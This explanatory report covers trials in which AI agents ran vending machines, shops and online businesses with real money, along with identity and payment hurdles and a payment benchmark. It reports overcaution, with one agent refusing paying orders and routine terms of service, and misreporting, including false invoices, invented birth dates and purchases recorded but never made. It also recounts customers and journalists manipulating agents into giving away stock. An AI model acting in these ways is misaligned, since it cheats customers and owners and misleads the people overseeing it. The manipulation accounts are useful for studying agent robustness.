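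Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) supports the doubts about the manager. It covers seven machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms. In one unnamed deployment, a manager agent had supervised two other agents for months. None of the agents at any location had made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs' staff regularly stepped in to help. A manager agent was therefore not enough to make a shop profitable, though it might still have reduced the losses.

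### Why the causes are hard to separate

Anthropic and Andon Labs kept adjusting the software throughout, and Anthropic acknowledges that the two phases have no clear boundary. The before-and-after comparison therefore measures the combined effect of everything that changed in 2025, including at least four changes that could have raised profits without any new tools.

The most obvious other explanation is the change of model. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September 2025, and the unbroken run of weekly profits began in October. The timing may be a coincidence, but a better model could have bargained, planned and resisted pressure more effectively even with the old tools.

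Customers also became less demanding. Anthropic says its employees had begun to tire of pressing the agent for deals. The number of discounts depends on them as well as on the agent:

*discounts given = discounts requested × share of requests approved*

An 80% fall in discounts could mean that the agent became much stricter while requests stayed the same. It could also mean that employees made 60% fewer requests and the agent approved them half as often, or that they made 80% fewer requests and the agent approved the same share. A log of requests as well as discounts would show which of these happened.

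Expansion is another possible cause. The profit chart combines all the locations, so new machines in New York and London could raise the total even if the original shop did no better. More sales also make weekly results steadier. A shop that earns a small average profit per sale will have fewer loss-making weeks if it sells 200 items a week than if it sells 20, because a single bad sale matters less.

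Finally, the mix of products changed. Employees can buy snacks anywhere, but a stress ball with their employer's logo is harder to find, so selling more branded goods could have raised the average margin even if the agent got no better at pricing drinks.

The price checks are still the change most likely to have had a real effect, because they directly address the earlier failure. The agent lost money on cubes by quoting prices without knowing the cost, and the new procedure made it find out the cost first. The case for the customer database or the reminders is weaker, since Anthropic reports no result that depends on either alone. To measure how much each change contributed, researchers would have to switch each one on and off separately while keeping the model and customers the same.

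Sales were also small. By late August 2025, the seven machines had taken in a little over $14,000, about $2,000 each. At a generous 40% margin, that would be $800 of profit per machine, which would not pay for many hours of an engineer's time. Anthropic and Andon Labs built the tools for research, so they had no reason to recover the engineering cost from snack sales, but any calculation of full-cost profit should include it.

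### Colleagues as customers

The office gave the agent several advantages that a new business would lack. Axel Backlund, Andon Labs' other co-founder, told The Cognitive Revolution that even a badly run vending machine gets customers from passing foot traffic. The founders also expected vandalism in a public place, according to Latent Space's *Reality*, another podcast interview. They therefore asked Anthropic, already a client, for space in its office. The shop had no competing seller beside it, although the free staff fridge limited what it could charge for ordinary drinks.

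Novelty probably increased sales. Employees bought metal cubes and branded hats partly because an AI was selling them, and the agent became a source of office jokes. This demand may fade, and it might not exist in an ordinary office.

The same curiosity made customers harder to deal with. At every location, Andon Labs recorded several attempts to manipulate its agents on most days. Its two founders disagreed about how typical this was. Petersson thought that if nobody knew an AI was running a machine, the simulated Vending-Bench would be a better guide to its performance than the machines at AI companies. Backlund expected people to try to trick any agent they could chat with. Both may be right, because customers have much less opportunity to manipulate an agent that only sets prices than one that also answers messages.

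People limited the damage when the tricks worked. In one case Andon Labs describes, an agent sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let the customer use the credit to pay the $1,000. The agent eventually asked Andon Labs for advice and cancelled the orders from that promotion. In another case, someone copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and persuaded an agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each. No order went through, because a person still had to approve the purchase. The shops' accounts therefore understate what such mistakes would cost an agent with full control of its money.

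The agents also managed cash badly even when nobody was tricking them. Petersson recalled one that tried to buy five items at about $500 each with about $1,600 in its account. When the purchase failed, it bought three and was left with about $100. A shop with so little cash cannot restock its popular products until it sells the expensive ones.

### The Wall Street Journal newsroom

By late 2025, Anthropic's employees had largely stopped trying to trick the agent, so the company looked for more determined testers. It lent a machine to the Wall Street Journal, where technology columnist Joanna Stern led the experiment. Anthropic says it gave the reporters control so they could test both the first-phase and second-phase set-ups in a hostile environment.

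The reporters tried to get free goods and succeeded. Wilkins, in *Anthropic’s Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt*, reports that the agent ordered a PlayStation 5 and live fish, and that the team ended the trial after three weeks. At one point everything in the machine was free. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) also reports that reporters talked the agent into giving away all its stock. WBUR's *Letting an AI bot run a vending machine* (2025), which introduces an interview with Stern, concludes that anyone who hires an AI for this job should expect to lose a lot of money.

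The new tools may still have helped, despite the large contrast with Anthropic's office. A price check can stop an agent from accidentally selling below cost, but it offers much less protection against a customer who convinces the agent that doing so is right. Anthropic suspects that many of the remaining problems arose because the model was trained to be helpful and so treated customers as a friend would.

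How often customers attack matters as much as how well the agent resists. Suppose one attempt in 100 empties the machine. If customers make five attempts a month, the shop loses its stock about once every 20 months and may be profitable in between. If people in a newsroom make 50 attempts a day, the same agent loses its stock about every two days.

Persistence makes attacks more effective too. Backlund said the agent usually resisted a trick that took one or two messages, but always gave in when someone built up a story over ten or more. Reporters have the time to do this and a reason to, because a machine that gives everything away makes a better article than one that charges fair prices. Most customers of a real shop have less to gain, but a few may try just as hard, especially if the agent sells something more valuable than snacks.

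The newsroom could also provide a better test of the tools than the office did. Its two set-ups had much the same customers within a few weeks, so comparing their losses would avoid some of the differences that separated Anthropic's first and second phases. The comparison would still be imperfect, because the reporters would have learned from the first round which tricks worked.

### Andon Labs' account of the machine in 2026

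The most optimistic account of the shop's later performance comes from Petersson, whose company operates it. He told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, that after six months the machine was doing so well that it had become "a bit boring", and that after a year he did not think humans could do much better. The six-month point roughly matches the start of the shop's profits in October 2025.

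Petersson gave no sales or profit figures, and nobody has published results from a person running the same machine under the same conditions. Andon Labs also has a commercial interest in agents doing well, because it announced a platform in September 2026 that lets other people hand their businesses over to them. The machine was at least still in use in 2026, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, and Andon Labs had others in the offices of OpenAI and xAI.

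Another test by journalists suggests that the agents had become harder to trick. Before a conference in June 2026, about 25 editors and reporters at Fortune asked an Andon Labs agent called Vendo to buy supplies for attendees, and immediately tried to trick it. Vendo refused to buy firearms or marijuana. It also rejected a letter from the hotel, naming senior Fortune staff, that an editor had forged using Claude.

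Vendo had more trouble with the volume of work. Faced with dozens of requests at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it had not made. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived just in time. Petersson acknowledged that the agent was very good at a single task but became overwhelmed by a hundred in parallel. Vendo was buying for the journalists rather than selling to them, so the test did not measure profit. The few dozen attempts at trickery were also far fewer than a busy public shop might face in a year.

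Andon Labs has had less success with a larger business. In April 2026 it opened a shop in San Francisco with a three-year lease, human staff and a Claude-based manager called Luna. The shop is in a good location for passing trade and started with $100,000. By September it had $60,000 left, according to Slashdot's summary of a reporter's visit, and its revenue was far below the cost of running the model.

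## Online businesses run with real money

A new online business has no passing customers, unlike an office vending machine, so its owner has to find strangers who want the product and trust the seller enough to pay. In three trials in 2026, AI agents ran 23 such businesses with real money, each for between one day and just over three days. The businesses made 12 sales in total, and none made a profit.

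### One day with an existing app

The shortest trial gave its agent the most to start with. Bottleneck Labs, a group that runs experiments with AI agents, describes the trial in *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*. The group gave an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol control of GutCheck, a simple iPhone app that was already in Apple's App Store and had 61 users. The agent also had $350, an email address, full control of a Mac computer and no limit on tokens. The group told it to grow the business as much as possible in 24 hours.

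The agent began by checking the app's cash, revenue, users and subscriptions. It improved some of the code but decided that growth was a better use of its time, and spent most of the day looking for a way to reach people. It couldn't post on Reddit or Product Hunt (a website where people announce new products) because of the limits of its browser tools, and login errors kept it from buying ads from Apple and Meta.

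The agent made more progress by asking a person for help. It emailed the founder of an irritable bowel syndrome support group, who gave it permission to promote the app on the group's forum. An anti-bot check then blocked the agent, so it asked the founder to post the message himself, and he agreed.

The agent also spent $99.50 on a campaign with a user-testing service to recruit 50 people to try the app. It set up the campaign to reward testers for buying the app, so the business's own money would have paid for any sales. In the last 12 hours it changed the price six times, starting with a discounted plan at $4.99 a year and ending with a free app just before the deadline. Bottleneck Labs attributes the cuts to panic, but making the app free is also a reasonable choice for an agent that has to maximise growth by a deadline and doesn't have to make a profit.

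GutCheck finished the day with 66 users and no new revenue. If all five new users came from the testing campaign, each cost about $20. The agent also lost three hours when its web browser used up the computer's memory and the machine restarted.

### How the $447 loss adds up

Bottleneck Labs' headline loss was $447, but the agent's balance fell by only $99.50, from $350 to $250.50, which is exactly what the testing campaign cost. The other $347.50 is almost certainly inference cost, because the group calculated the headline loss for its next trial by adding inference cost to the money the agents spent.

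The amount also fits the agent's token use. GPT-5.6 Sol costs $5 per million input tokens, according to Osmani, and Simon Willison's weblog quotes OpenAI offering a 90% discount on input stored from earlier requests. The agent used 320.7 million input tokens, which would cost about $1,600 with no discount and $160 with the discount on all of them. A bill of $347.50 would mean the discount covered roughly nine-tenths of the input, which is plausible for an agent that rereads its history at every step.

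The agent lost $99.50 in cash, or $447 including the cost of inference. If it had paid for its own inference, it would have run out of money before the day ended.

### Seven agents with $300 each

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (September 2026) describes a larger trial. Seven agents, each based on a different model, received $300, a Mac computer, web search, a bank account, an email address and an account with the payment company Stripe. They started without a product and were told to make as much money as they could in 72 hours.

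The agents mostly chose services they could deliver by computer. The Qwen 3.8 agent offered to check software projects for a fee, and the Grok 4.5 agent rewrote résumés. The GPT-5.6 Sol agent offered to fix a company's landing page, the first page visitors see, within 48 hours. It sent 20 messages to possible clients and received no replies.

Together, the agents sent 2,797 emails, many of them spam, and their paid advertisements appeared only 76 times. They attracted 11 genuine visitors and no customers. Qwen's agent persuaded one software developer to recommend its service publicly in exchange for a free check, but that brought in no money. Grok's agent paid itself $5, which Bottleneck Labs rightly leaves out of revenue.

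The seven agents' combined balance fell from $2,100 to $1,740.20, so they spent an average of $51 each. Inference cost about $2,800 in total, or $400 per agent. If an agent had paid this average from its own account, inference alone would have used up its $300.

Almost every agent was inactive for most of the trial. The agents could pause themselves, and the one based on Meta's Muse did so for more than 40 hours in a row. A pause can be sensible after sending offers, since people need time to reply and an inactive agent uses no tokens. But the agents had no customers and most of their money left, so they could have used that time to try another product or another way of reaching people.

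The agents used tools 27,053 times, or about 54 times per agent for every hour of the planned 72, compared with 47 times an hour in the GutCheck trial. Bottleneck Labs stopped the Qwen and Grok agents early because of their spam and false invoices, so the true hourly rate was higher. Very little of this work presented an offer to someone who wanted to buy.

### Fifteen businesses in Make Me a Million-Bench

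Andon Labs set stricter rules for Make Me a Million-Bench, which it published on December 5, 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 per business. The agents chose the products, built the websites and sold to the public for 77 hours starting on November 30.

Faisal reports that each business had a US bank account, a debit card, Stripe payments, web hosting, a browser and email. The agents could also start other agents to help them. They had to follow four rules:

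- They could not contact strangers to sell to them.
- Customers had to be able to get refunds easily.
- The agents had to deliver each product within 24 hours.
- The product could not be something a customer could get just by asking a chatbot.

The table shows the results by model. Spending is calculated by adding each model's revenue to its loss.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Spending | Total loss | Average loss per business |
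|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $447 | $447 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $697.91 | $1,711 | $1,013 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128.00 | $1,410 | $1,282 | $256 |
| All | 12 | $825.91 | $3,568 | $2,742 | $183 |

Astra's total loss matches the headline figure from the GutCheck trial only by coincidence. The losses here exclude the cost of inference, which Andon Labs has not published. If inference cost $400 per agent, as in Bottleneck Labs' seven-model trial, it would add $6,000 for the 15 businesses, more than twice the reported loss. The actual cost could be quite different because the models and their prices differed.

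### What customers bought

Most of the revenue came from two of Fable's businesses. Rescheck Desk sold builders the energy-code reports they need for a permit, and Same Day Funeral Programs sold printed funeral programmes.

| Fable's business | Sales | Revenue | Spending | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescheck Desk | 4 | $316 | $450 | $134 |
| Same Day Funeral Programs | 2 | $338 | $841 | $503 |
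| Santa Picked Up and Translated by Tomorrow | 5 | $44 | $325 | $281 |
| Tacky & Bright | 0 | $0 | $95 | $95 |

Customers with a deadline, such as builders waiting for a permit or families planning a funeral, are good prospects for a new seller with no reputation. They know what they need, are likely to search for it, and may care more about speed than the lowest price. The agents in Bottleneck Labs' trial instead offered résumé rewrites and software checks to people who had not asked for them.

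Low prices also made it hard to recover the cost of advertising. A permit report brought in an average of $79 and a funeral order $169, while the five sales by Santa Picked Up and Translated by Tomorrow averaged less than $9.

All 15 businesses lost money, but some came closer to a profit than others. They made so few sales that luck could easily have changed individual results. If the extra sales had cost nothing to make or fulfill, two more permit reports would have put Rescheck Desk in profit, and three more funeral orders would have done the same for Same Day Funeral Programs.

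### Why advertising lost money

All 12 sales came through Google Ads, which charges an advertiser when someone clicks on an advertisement. According to Faisal, 1.7% of the people who clicked on Fable's advertisements bought something, compared with a typical rate of about 4% for businesses run by people. The effect on profit follows from a short formula:

*profit per click = share of visitors who buy × (price − cost of delivery) − cost of the click*

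Suppose a $79 report costs nothing to produce and each ad click costs $2. If 1.7% of clicks lead to a sale, a click brings in $1.34 on average, so the business loses 66 cents per click. At 4%, a click brings in $3.16 and the business gains $1.16. At the lower rate, an agent that advertises more increases its losses.

Judging by Fable's own figures, a better conversion rate would probably have made a large difference. Eleven sales at a 1.7% conversion rate imply about 650 clicks. If 4% of those visitors had bought something at the same average price, Fable would have made about 26 sales and taken in about $1,640. That would have nearly covered the $1,711 it spent, before counting inference and the extra cost of filling the orders.

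That comparison may be unfair to Fable. A typical business has been open for more than three days and may have reviews and returning customers. A person who started the same business with the same money might also fall well short of 4%. None of the three trials included a human baseline, so it's unclear how much of the low conversion rate was due to the agent and how much to its website being new.

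### How Astra came first without a sale

The benchmark ranks the models by average profit, and Astra lost the least because it spent the least. It spent $65 per business on advertising and about $24 on everything else. Fable spent nearly four times as much in total and got back about 41 cents for each dollar it spent, while Gemini got back about 9 cents.

Faisal quotes Andon Labs as saying that Astra won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". A business that spent nothing would have finished with its full $1,000, ahead of all 15 businesses. Astra came closest to that result. When every business is losing money on its sales, a ranking by profit mainly favors those that do less.

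Restraint can be a valuable skill, because an owner would rather have an agent that stops after losing $89 than one that keeps spending on a bad idea. An agent that always bought more advertising would be dangerous with a larger budget. Astra's first place would be good evidence of business judgement if it had tested demand, found that customers cost too much to acquire, and stopped.

The evidence for Astra's conclusion is weak. The Chinese outlet 新智元, in *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), relays Andon Labs' view that the conclusion came more from pessimism than from data. Astra also bought too little advertising to learn much. If its clicks cost about as much as Fable's, $65 would have paid for around 25 visitors. At Fable's conversion rate, that many visitors would produce at least one sale only about a third of the time, so the lack of sales was weak evidence about whether the product was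 any good.

Some of Astra's caution also cost it possible revenue. According to Faisal, it applied the 24-hour delivery limit too strictly and refused some orders from people who were ready to pay, including one involving a Santa actor who was available in time. It also refused to accept websites' terms of service for a business and asked for human help 21 times. Andon Labs' rules allowed no human help, so an agent that depended on it could do less.

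A ranking by revenue would put Fable first and Astra last, but an agent could win it by spending $1,000 on advertising to sell $700 worth of goods. Profit is still the right measure of whether a business supports itself, but revenue and the cost of gaining each customer are better indicators of which model is closest to running a business that could.

In a three-day trial where nobody makes a profit, an agent that refuses to spend will finish with more money than agents that spend. A longer trial could show whether refusing was good judgement or simple pessimism, because the agent would end up with less money than any businesses that became profitable.

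### Finding customers as the bottleneck

The number of sales depends on three steps:

*sales = people who see the offer × share who visit × share who buy*

In the GutCheck trial, the agent had a working product and could improve it, but it couldn't get onto most of the websites where it might have promoted the product, so more programming skill would have made little difference.

In the seven-model trial, the agents' emails reached plenty of inboxes, but very few people visited the agents' websites. With 11 visitors, even a good business would probably have made no sales. At the 4% conversion rate that Faisal gives for businesses run by people, 11 visitors produce no sale about 64% of the time, and at Fable's 1.7%, 83% of the time. The trial therefore provides almost no evidence about whether people who saw the services would have bought them.

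Fable attracted roughly 60 times as many visitors as the seven Bottleneck Labs agents combined, and some of those visitors paid. Its remaining problem was that it spent too much to get each customer. This is progress, because an owner can try to improve an advertising campaign that loses money by changing the price, the wording or the audience, but has nothing to adjust if the business has no visitors.

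This also helps explain why the results look so much worse than those of the task benchmarks. Fable 5.2 produced acceptable work on 41.3% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, where every project came with a client. In Make Me a Million-Bench, it had to choose something people wanted, make them aware of it and convince them to trust a website that was hours old.

### How the set-ups could change the result

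The three trials differed in so many ways that their results cannot be read as a ranking of the models.

| | GutCheck | Seven-model trial | Make Me a Million-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| Money per business | $350 | $300 | $1,000 |
| Starting point | App with 61 users | No product | No product |
| Goal | Growth | Money | Profit |
| Time | 24 hours | 72 hours | 77 hours |
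| Main way of reaching people | Email and paid testers | Email | Google Ads |
| Contacting strangers | Agent did it | Agents did it | Not allowed |
| Revenue | $0 | $0 | $825.91 |
| Loss before inference | $99.50 | $359.80 | $2,742 |
| Inference | About $347.50 | About $2,800 | Not published |

Starting with an existing product saves the agent time, and existing users can recommend the product or pay for an upgrade. But it limits the agent to a market that someone else chose. The GutCheck agent had to promote a digestive health app even if there was little demand for it, whereas Fable could try five ideas, two of which brought in most of its revenue.

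Starting money probably mattered less. The agents in the seven-model trial ended with 83% of their money, and those in Make Me a Million-Bench ended with 82% of theirs, including revenue. A larger budget, such as $10,000 each, would not have helped agents that had no good way to spend $300.

Access to advertising may explain much of the difference in revenue. Login errors kept the GutCheck agent out of two advertising systems, while the agents in Make Me a Million-Bench could use Google Ads. An agent with a working advertising account can reach people already searching for its product. The newer models may also have been better at choosing products and writing advertisements, but the trials differed in both models and sales channels, so the two effects can't be separated.

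The ban on contacting strangers stopped Bottleneck Labs' agents from using the method they had used most. It may have done little harm to sales, since 2,797 emails had produced no customers, and it may even have helped by directing the agents towards people who were looking to buy something. But a few polite emails can be an effective way to start a business for a person with a good reputation and a short list of likely clients.

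The other rules had mixed effects. The 24-hour limit ruled out many handmade or custom products, but fast delivery was the main attraction of the funeral programmes. Easy refunds can reduce revenue, though they may persuade a cautious customer to try an unknown seller. The chatbot rule excluded some of the cheapest products for an agent to make, but customers have little reason to pay for those.

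The goal an agent is given also affects how much it earns. Making GutCheck free was reasonable for gaining users but not for making money. If Bottleneck Labs had asked for profit, the same agent might have kept charging for GutCheck and spent nothing on testers, finishing with fewer users and a smaller loss.

### What three days can test

Three days is long enough to see whether an agent can launch a business and make a first sale. Fable chose products, built websites, advertised them and took payments from strangers within 77 hours. If an agent can't get its website online or receive a payment in that time, more time might not fix the problem.

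A 77-hour run is too short to show whether a business would be profitable, because the set-up costs come before most of the income. If an agent spends $100 setting up a business that then earns $5 a day, the business breaks even after 20 days and makes $1,725 in profit in its first year. After 77 hours, though, it is still down $84 and would rank below a business that spent only $50 and earned nothing.

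Slow sales cause a similar problem. Averaging one sale a week could be a good result for a business selling a $2,000 service, but that business would have about a 63% chance of making no sales in a 77-hour trial and looking like a failure.

A short trial also favours paid advertisements, which can bring visitors on the first day. Search rankings, reviews and recommendations take longer to build up but can bring in customers at a much lower cost. An agent that spent three days writing useful guides for builders might have gained no customers by the deadline, even if the guides later brought in steady business.

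The time of year can distort the result in either direction. Make Me a Million-Bench began on the Monday after Thanksgiving, one of the busiest online shopping days in the United States, when competition from large retailers may have made advertising more expensive. The season also created demand for Santa Picked Up, which made four sales before the trial ended, three weeks before Christmas. Its sales during the three-day trial would be a poor guide to its income in December, and especially in January.

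Andon Labs gives agents a simulated year in Vending-Bench 2, which is enough time to recover from a bad order or benefit from a good supplier. An agent running a real business needs a similar chance to learn. Running the business for several months would cost more and require more supervision, but it would show whether the agent learns to spend less to find each customer, and whether any of those customers come back.

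## Accounts, identity and access to payments

Claude Fable 5.2 could accept payments from strangers within three days of starting a business partly because Andon Labs had already arranged the bank account and the payment service. A person setting these up can prove their name and birth date with documents, which an AI agent doesn't have. An agent also cannot own a company or sign a contract in its own right, so a person or company has to be the legal owner of any business it runs.

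The owner's role is easiest to see in Andon Labs' physical businesses. The company signed the lease on a café in Stockholm, then handed the café and a budget to an agent called Mona, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). In San Francisco, the shop manager Luna hired two full-time workers, but Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay.

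### From sign-up to payout

An online business usually needs everything in this table before its owner can spend what customers pay. The order varies, and some businesses can skip the marketplace.

| Step | What it is for | How it can stop an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Legal owner | Signs contracts, owes tax and owns the money | An agent cannot be one |
| Email address and phone number | Opening other accounts and receiving security codes | Bot checks, or no access to the phone |
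| Domain and hosting | Giving customers a website to visit | No working card to pay for them |
| Bank account | Holding the money | The bank has to identify the owner |
| Payment processor | Taking card payments | Checks on the owner and the business |
| Marketplace or advertising account | Reaching customers | Identity checks, login errors, limits on new accounts |
| Payout | Moving the money to the owner's bank | The platform can withhold it |

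An agent with a 90% chance of passing each of the six steps after the first would pass all six 53% of the time. Retrying helps when a step fails because of a glitch, but not when the agent lacks a required document.

An agent can have an account and still be unable to use it. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes how the agent in the one-day GutCheck trial struggled to pay for its user-testing campaign. It created a virtual card through its bank but couldn't retrieve the security code, because that part of the bank's service was broken. Its login to a second card expired, and it logged back in with the wrong email address, which had an empty wallet. It then tried a bank transfer, which required the account's login details, but it had only API keys for some of the bank's functions. Finally, it emailed the seller for payment instructions.

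Only the wrong email address was clearly the agent's own mistake. Bottleneck Labs acknowledges that it hadn't tested the card service well enough. In a 24-hour trial, time lost to a broken card looks the same in the results as time lost to poor judgement, so experimenters should make a small payment from every account before the trial starts.

### What the experimenters supplied

The main trials differ in how much of this path people completed in advance.

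| Trial | Supplied at the start | Left to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2 | A simulated machine, bank balance and customers | Suppliers, stock and prices |
| Project Vend | A shop, a checkout, office customers and staff to place orders | Suppliers, stock and prices |
| GutCheck | An app on sale, a bank account, a virtual card and an email address | Advertising accounts and new users |
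| Seven-model trial | A bank account, Stripe, an email address and a browser meant to cope with bot checks | A product, any further accounts and customers |
| Make Me a Million-Bench | A bank account, a debit card, Stripe, hosting, a browser and email | A product, any further accounts and customers |

In all the real-money trials, people provided the legal owner and the account that held the money. The trials therefore measured what an agent could do once it had a bank account, not whether it could get one by itself.

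A trial that supplied nothing would measure something else. Most agents would probably stop at an early identity check, and their zero income would reveal nothing about whether they could choose a product or sell it. A simple formula connects the two kinds of trial:

*expected income with nothing supplied = chance of getting the accounts × expected income with the accounts*

Suppose an agent would earn $500 a month with working accounts but has a one in 20 chance of getting them. If no one supplies the accounts, its expected income is $25 a month. For a company that plans to provide them, the $500 is the relevant figure. Someone worried about an agent supporting itself without a sponsor needs both the $500 and the one in 20 chance, because an agent that always gets its accounts but earns only $25 a month with them would have the same expected income.

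The $25 would understate the risk if the agent could keep trying, since it needs to succeed only once. With twenty independent attempts, it would succeed at least once about 64% of the time. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, though, because the same missing document would make all of them fail.

### Terms of service and birth dates

Andon Labs supplied accounts for the agents in Make Me a Million-Bench, but the agents still encountered sign-up forms. Faisal reports that Astra refused to accept terms of service and that Claude Fable 5.2 refused to enter a false birth date, calling it "a false statement about identity". Gemini 4 Neon twice entered invented birth dates. It was also the most independent of the three models and completed tasks that the others passed to a person.

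Astra's refusal is the hardest of these to judge because it depends on Astra's instructions, whereas an invented birth date is false under any instructions. Terms of service are a contract, and an employee needs the company's authority to accept them on its behalf. Astra was too cautious if its instructions gave it that authority, but it was reasonable to ask if they didn't cover the matter.

Gaps in provisioning can therefore give a less honest agent an advantage, at least at first, because it gets an account that an honest agent has to do without. The advantage may not last, because a platform that later asks for documents can close the account or hold its money, possibly after customers have paid. In this trial, Neon didn't profit from the invented dates.

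Experimenters could remove much of the problem by giving each agent the owner's true details and written permission to accept ordinary terms. An agent that still refused would clearly be too cautious, and inventing details would be unjustified. The owner would have to trust the agent with personal information, which is risky when the agent is also emailing strangers.

### Upwork's rules for account holders

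Most of the projects in SWE-Lancer and the Remote Labor Index came from Upwork or its freelancers, but an agent without a verified human or company behind it couldn't apply for that work. Upwork's terms, as quoted by the terms-tracking service ConductAtlas, let it verify an account at registration and periodically afterwards. The checks, which can involve government documents, cover the holder's identity, location, authority to act for a business, and ownership of the email address and financial accounts.

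According to a copy of Upwork's *Verify your identity as a freelancer*, a freelancer who doesn't complete verification can't submit proposals, accept direct offers or withdraw earnings, and in serious cases the money may go back to clients. An evaluation on such a platform should count income only once the owner can withdraw it.

Upwork has also been making automated access harder. In 2025 it added bot checks at sign-in, password resets and phone verification, and increased the number of identity-verified freelancers by 22%. It tightened its rules on AI use that September, according to Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions. The rules apply to users worldwide.

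However, Upwork allows agents that work for a verified user. In July 2026 it introduced terms for a trial that lets outside AI agents connect to the site and take limited actions, according to ConductAtlas. Invited users can connect agents to their own accounts, according to ConductAtlas' *AI Agent Compliance with Laws*. Researchers could use a trial like this to measure how much an agent adds to a freelancer's income. The result would overstate what the agent could earn as a newcomer, because it would be using the freelancer's identity and reviews.

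### New accounts and inherited ones

A new account is at a disadvantage even after its owner passes every check. It has no reviews, and fraud checks often treat new accounts as suspicious. *How NewForm Reduced Manual Account Bans by 90%*, a case study from SEON, which sells such checks, describes newly created email addresses with no online history as a reliable sign of a fake account. SEON also flags people whom other platforms in its network have reported, so an agent reported on one site may find it harder to join another.

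Every agent in the seven-model trial started with a clean inbox. Bottleneck Labs reports that Qwen's agent soon reached the sending limit on its address. It then bought a subscription to a second email service and sent another 113 messages before that service temporarily blocked it. The limits worked as intended, since the recipients hadn't asked for the emails. But honest new users have to start under similar limits, because a provider has little evidence on the first day to distinguish them from spammers.

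The GutCheck agent inherited an app and its users, but it had a new email address and no working advertising accounts. An older company would usually also come with a mailing list, customer reviews and an advertising account with a payment history, and the same agent might earn much more with those.

An inherited account also gives the owner more to lose. *Meta's Own AI Agent Helps Businessman Sue Meta for $75,000* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that Joe Thomas, who runs an epoxy countertop business in South Carolina, is suing Meta for that amount over a suspended Facebook account. Thomas alleges that his AI assistant triggered the suspension, which disrupted the business and its marketing. Any sales lost to such a suspension belong in the agent's profit calculation, but an evaluation that uses only disposable accounts will not record them.

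A human baseline would help separate the handicap of a new account from the agent's own weaknesses. A person with the same new accounts would also have no reviews and face the same sending limits, but could phone the support desk and show a passport.

### Agent wallets and x402

An agent wallet is software that holds digital money and signs payments when the agent decides to buy something. Anyone can create a basic cryptocurrency wallet without a bank account or an identity check, so it avoids several of the steps between sign-up and payout. The most widely used way for software to pay from one is x402, a standard that makes payment part of an ordinary web request. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis from the blockchain-tracking company TRM Labs, explains how it works:

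1. The buyer's software requests something from a server, such as a share price.
2. The server replies with the web's code for "payment required" and a price.
3. The buyer's software repeats the request with a signed authorisation to pay.
4. An intermediary called a facilitator checks the authorisation and records the payment on a blockchain, a shared public ledger.

The server can then deliver the data. Nearly all of these payments are in USDC, a digital token designed to stay worth one dollar. According to the documentation for Base, one of the blockchains that carry them, the agent doesn't need a subscription or a separate access key for each supplier.

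An agent that sells things needs more than a wallet. Most consumers pay by card, so a business selling funeral programmes would still need a payment processor. Exchanges that convert tokens into dollars usually check identity, although an agent that paid for its computing in cryptocurrency might not need to convert its tokens. There is also no established way to reverse a payment that has passed through a chain of agents, according to Visa, which notes that card dispute rules assume one clear order.

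### Spending decisions in the Agent Money Benchmark

An agent that controls a wallet can also lose money by paying dishonest sellers. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested 12 models on 80 payment tasks with simulated sellers and 76 financial research questions with live data. The purchases were small but used real USDC. In each payment task, the agent had a budget, chose what to buy, and submitted an expense report that software checked against the payment record.

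Some of the sellers set traps. In one task, two models had each made 12 purchases at $0.001 when a seller asked them to pay again for a document they already had. Claude Opus 5.5 refused, bought the document from another seller for $0.010 and passed. Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid the extra $0.001 and failed, even though it spent less in total. Across the benchmark, Opus refused all nine requests of this kind that it received, and Sonnet paid all nine.

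The table gives the share of tasks that five of the models completed.

| Model | Calculation and accounting | Buying within a budget | Dishonest sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 100% | 100% | 96.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.3% | 100% | 96.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 88.9% | 100% | 26.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 51.9% | 74.1% | 7.7% |

Sonnet never failed a budget task, so a test with only honest sellers would have missed its main weakness. Across all models, 112 of the 141 successful traps were repeat charges or prices above the published list. A scaffold could catch most of these by comparing every charge with past receipts and the list price, and Chen and colleagues recommend such checks before payment. Anthropic required similar price checks in Project Vend.

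The benchmark's headline measure, estimated waste, needs more care:

*waste per $100 = $50 × wasted share of payment-task costs + $50 × wasted share of research costs*

All the money spent on a failed payment task counts as waste, including the cost of inference. For a research answer that scores 80 out of 100, 20% of the spending counts as waste. Total waste ranged from $21.0 for Fable 5.2 to $70.8 for GPT-6 Luna. But $19.60 of Fable's waste came from research answers that scored below 100, and Fable spent an average of $2.20 per research question on inference and less than one cent on data. Its total waste is therefore a poor measure of how much money a dishonest seller could take from it.

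The budgets were also tiny, and each model attempted each task only once. An agent might check a $5,000 invoice more carefully than a charge of a tenth of a cent, or it might make the same mistake with far more money. BlockRun, the company behind the benchmark, operates the service the models ran through, so it has a commercial interest in agents that buy things.

### How much money agents exchange

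Public blockchains record every x402 payment, but the records don't show whether an agent or an ordinary script made it. Hodge counted about $52.7 million in 198.9 million transactions from May 2025, an average of roughly 26 cents each. Removing payments that addresses made to themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers left $25.62 million.

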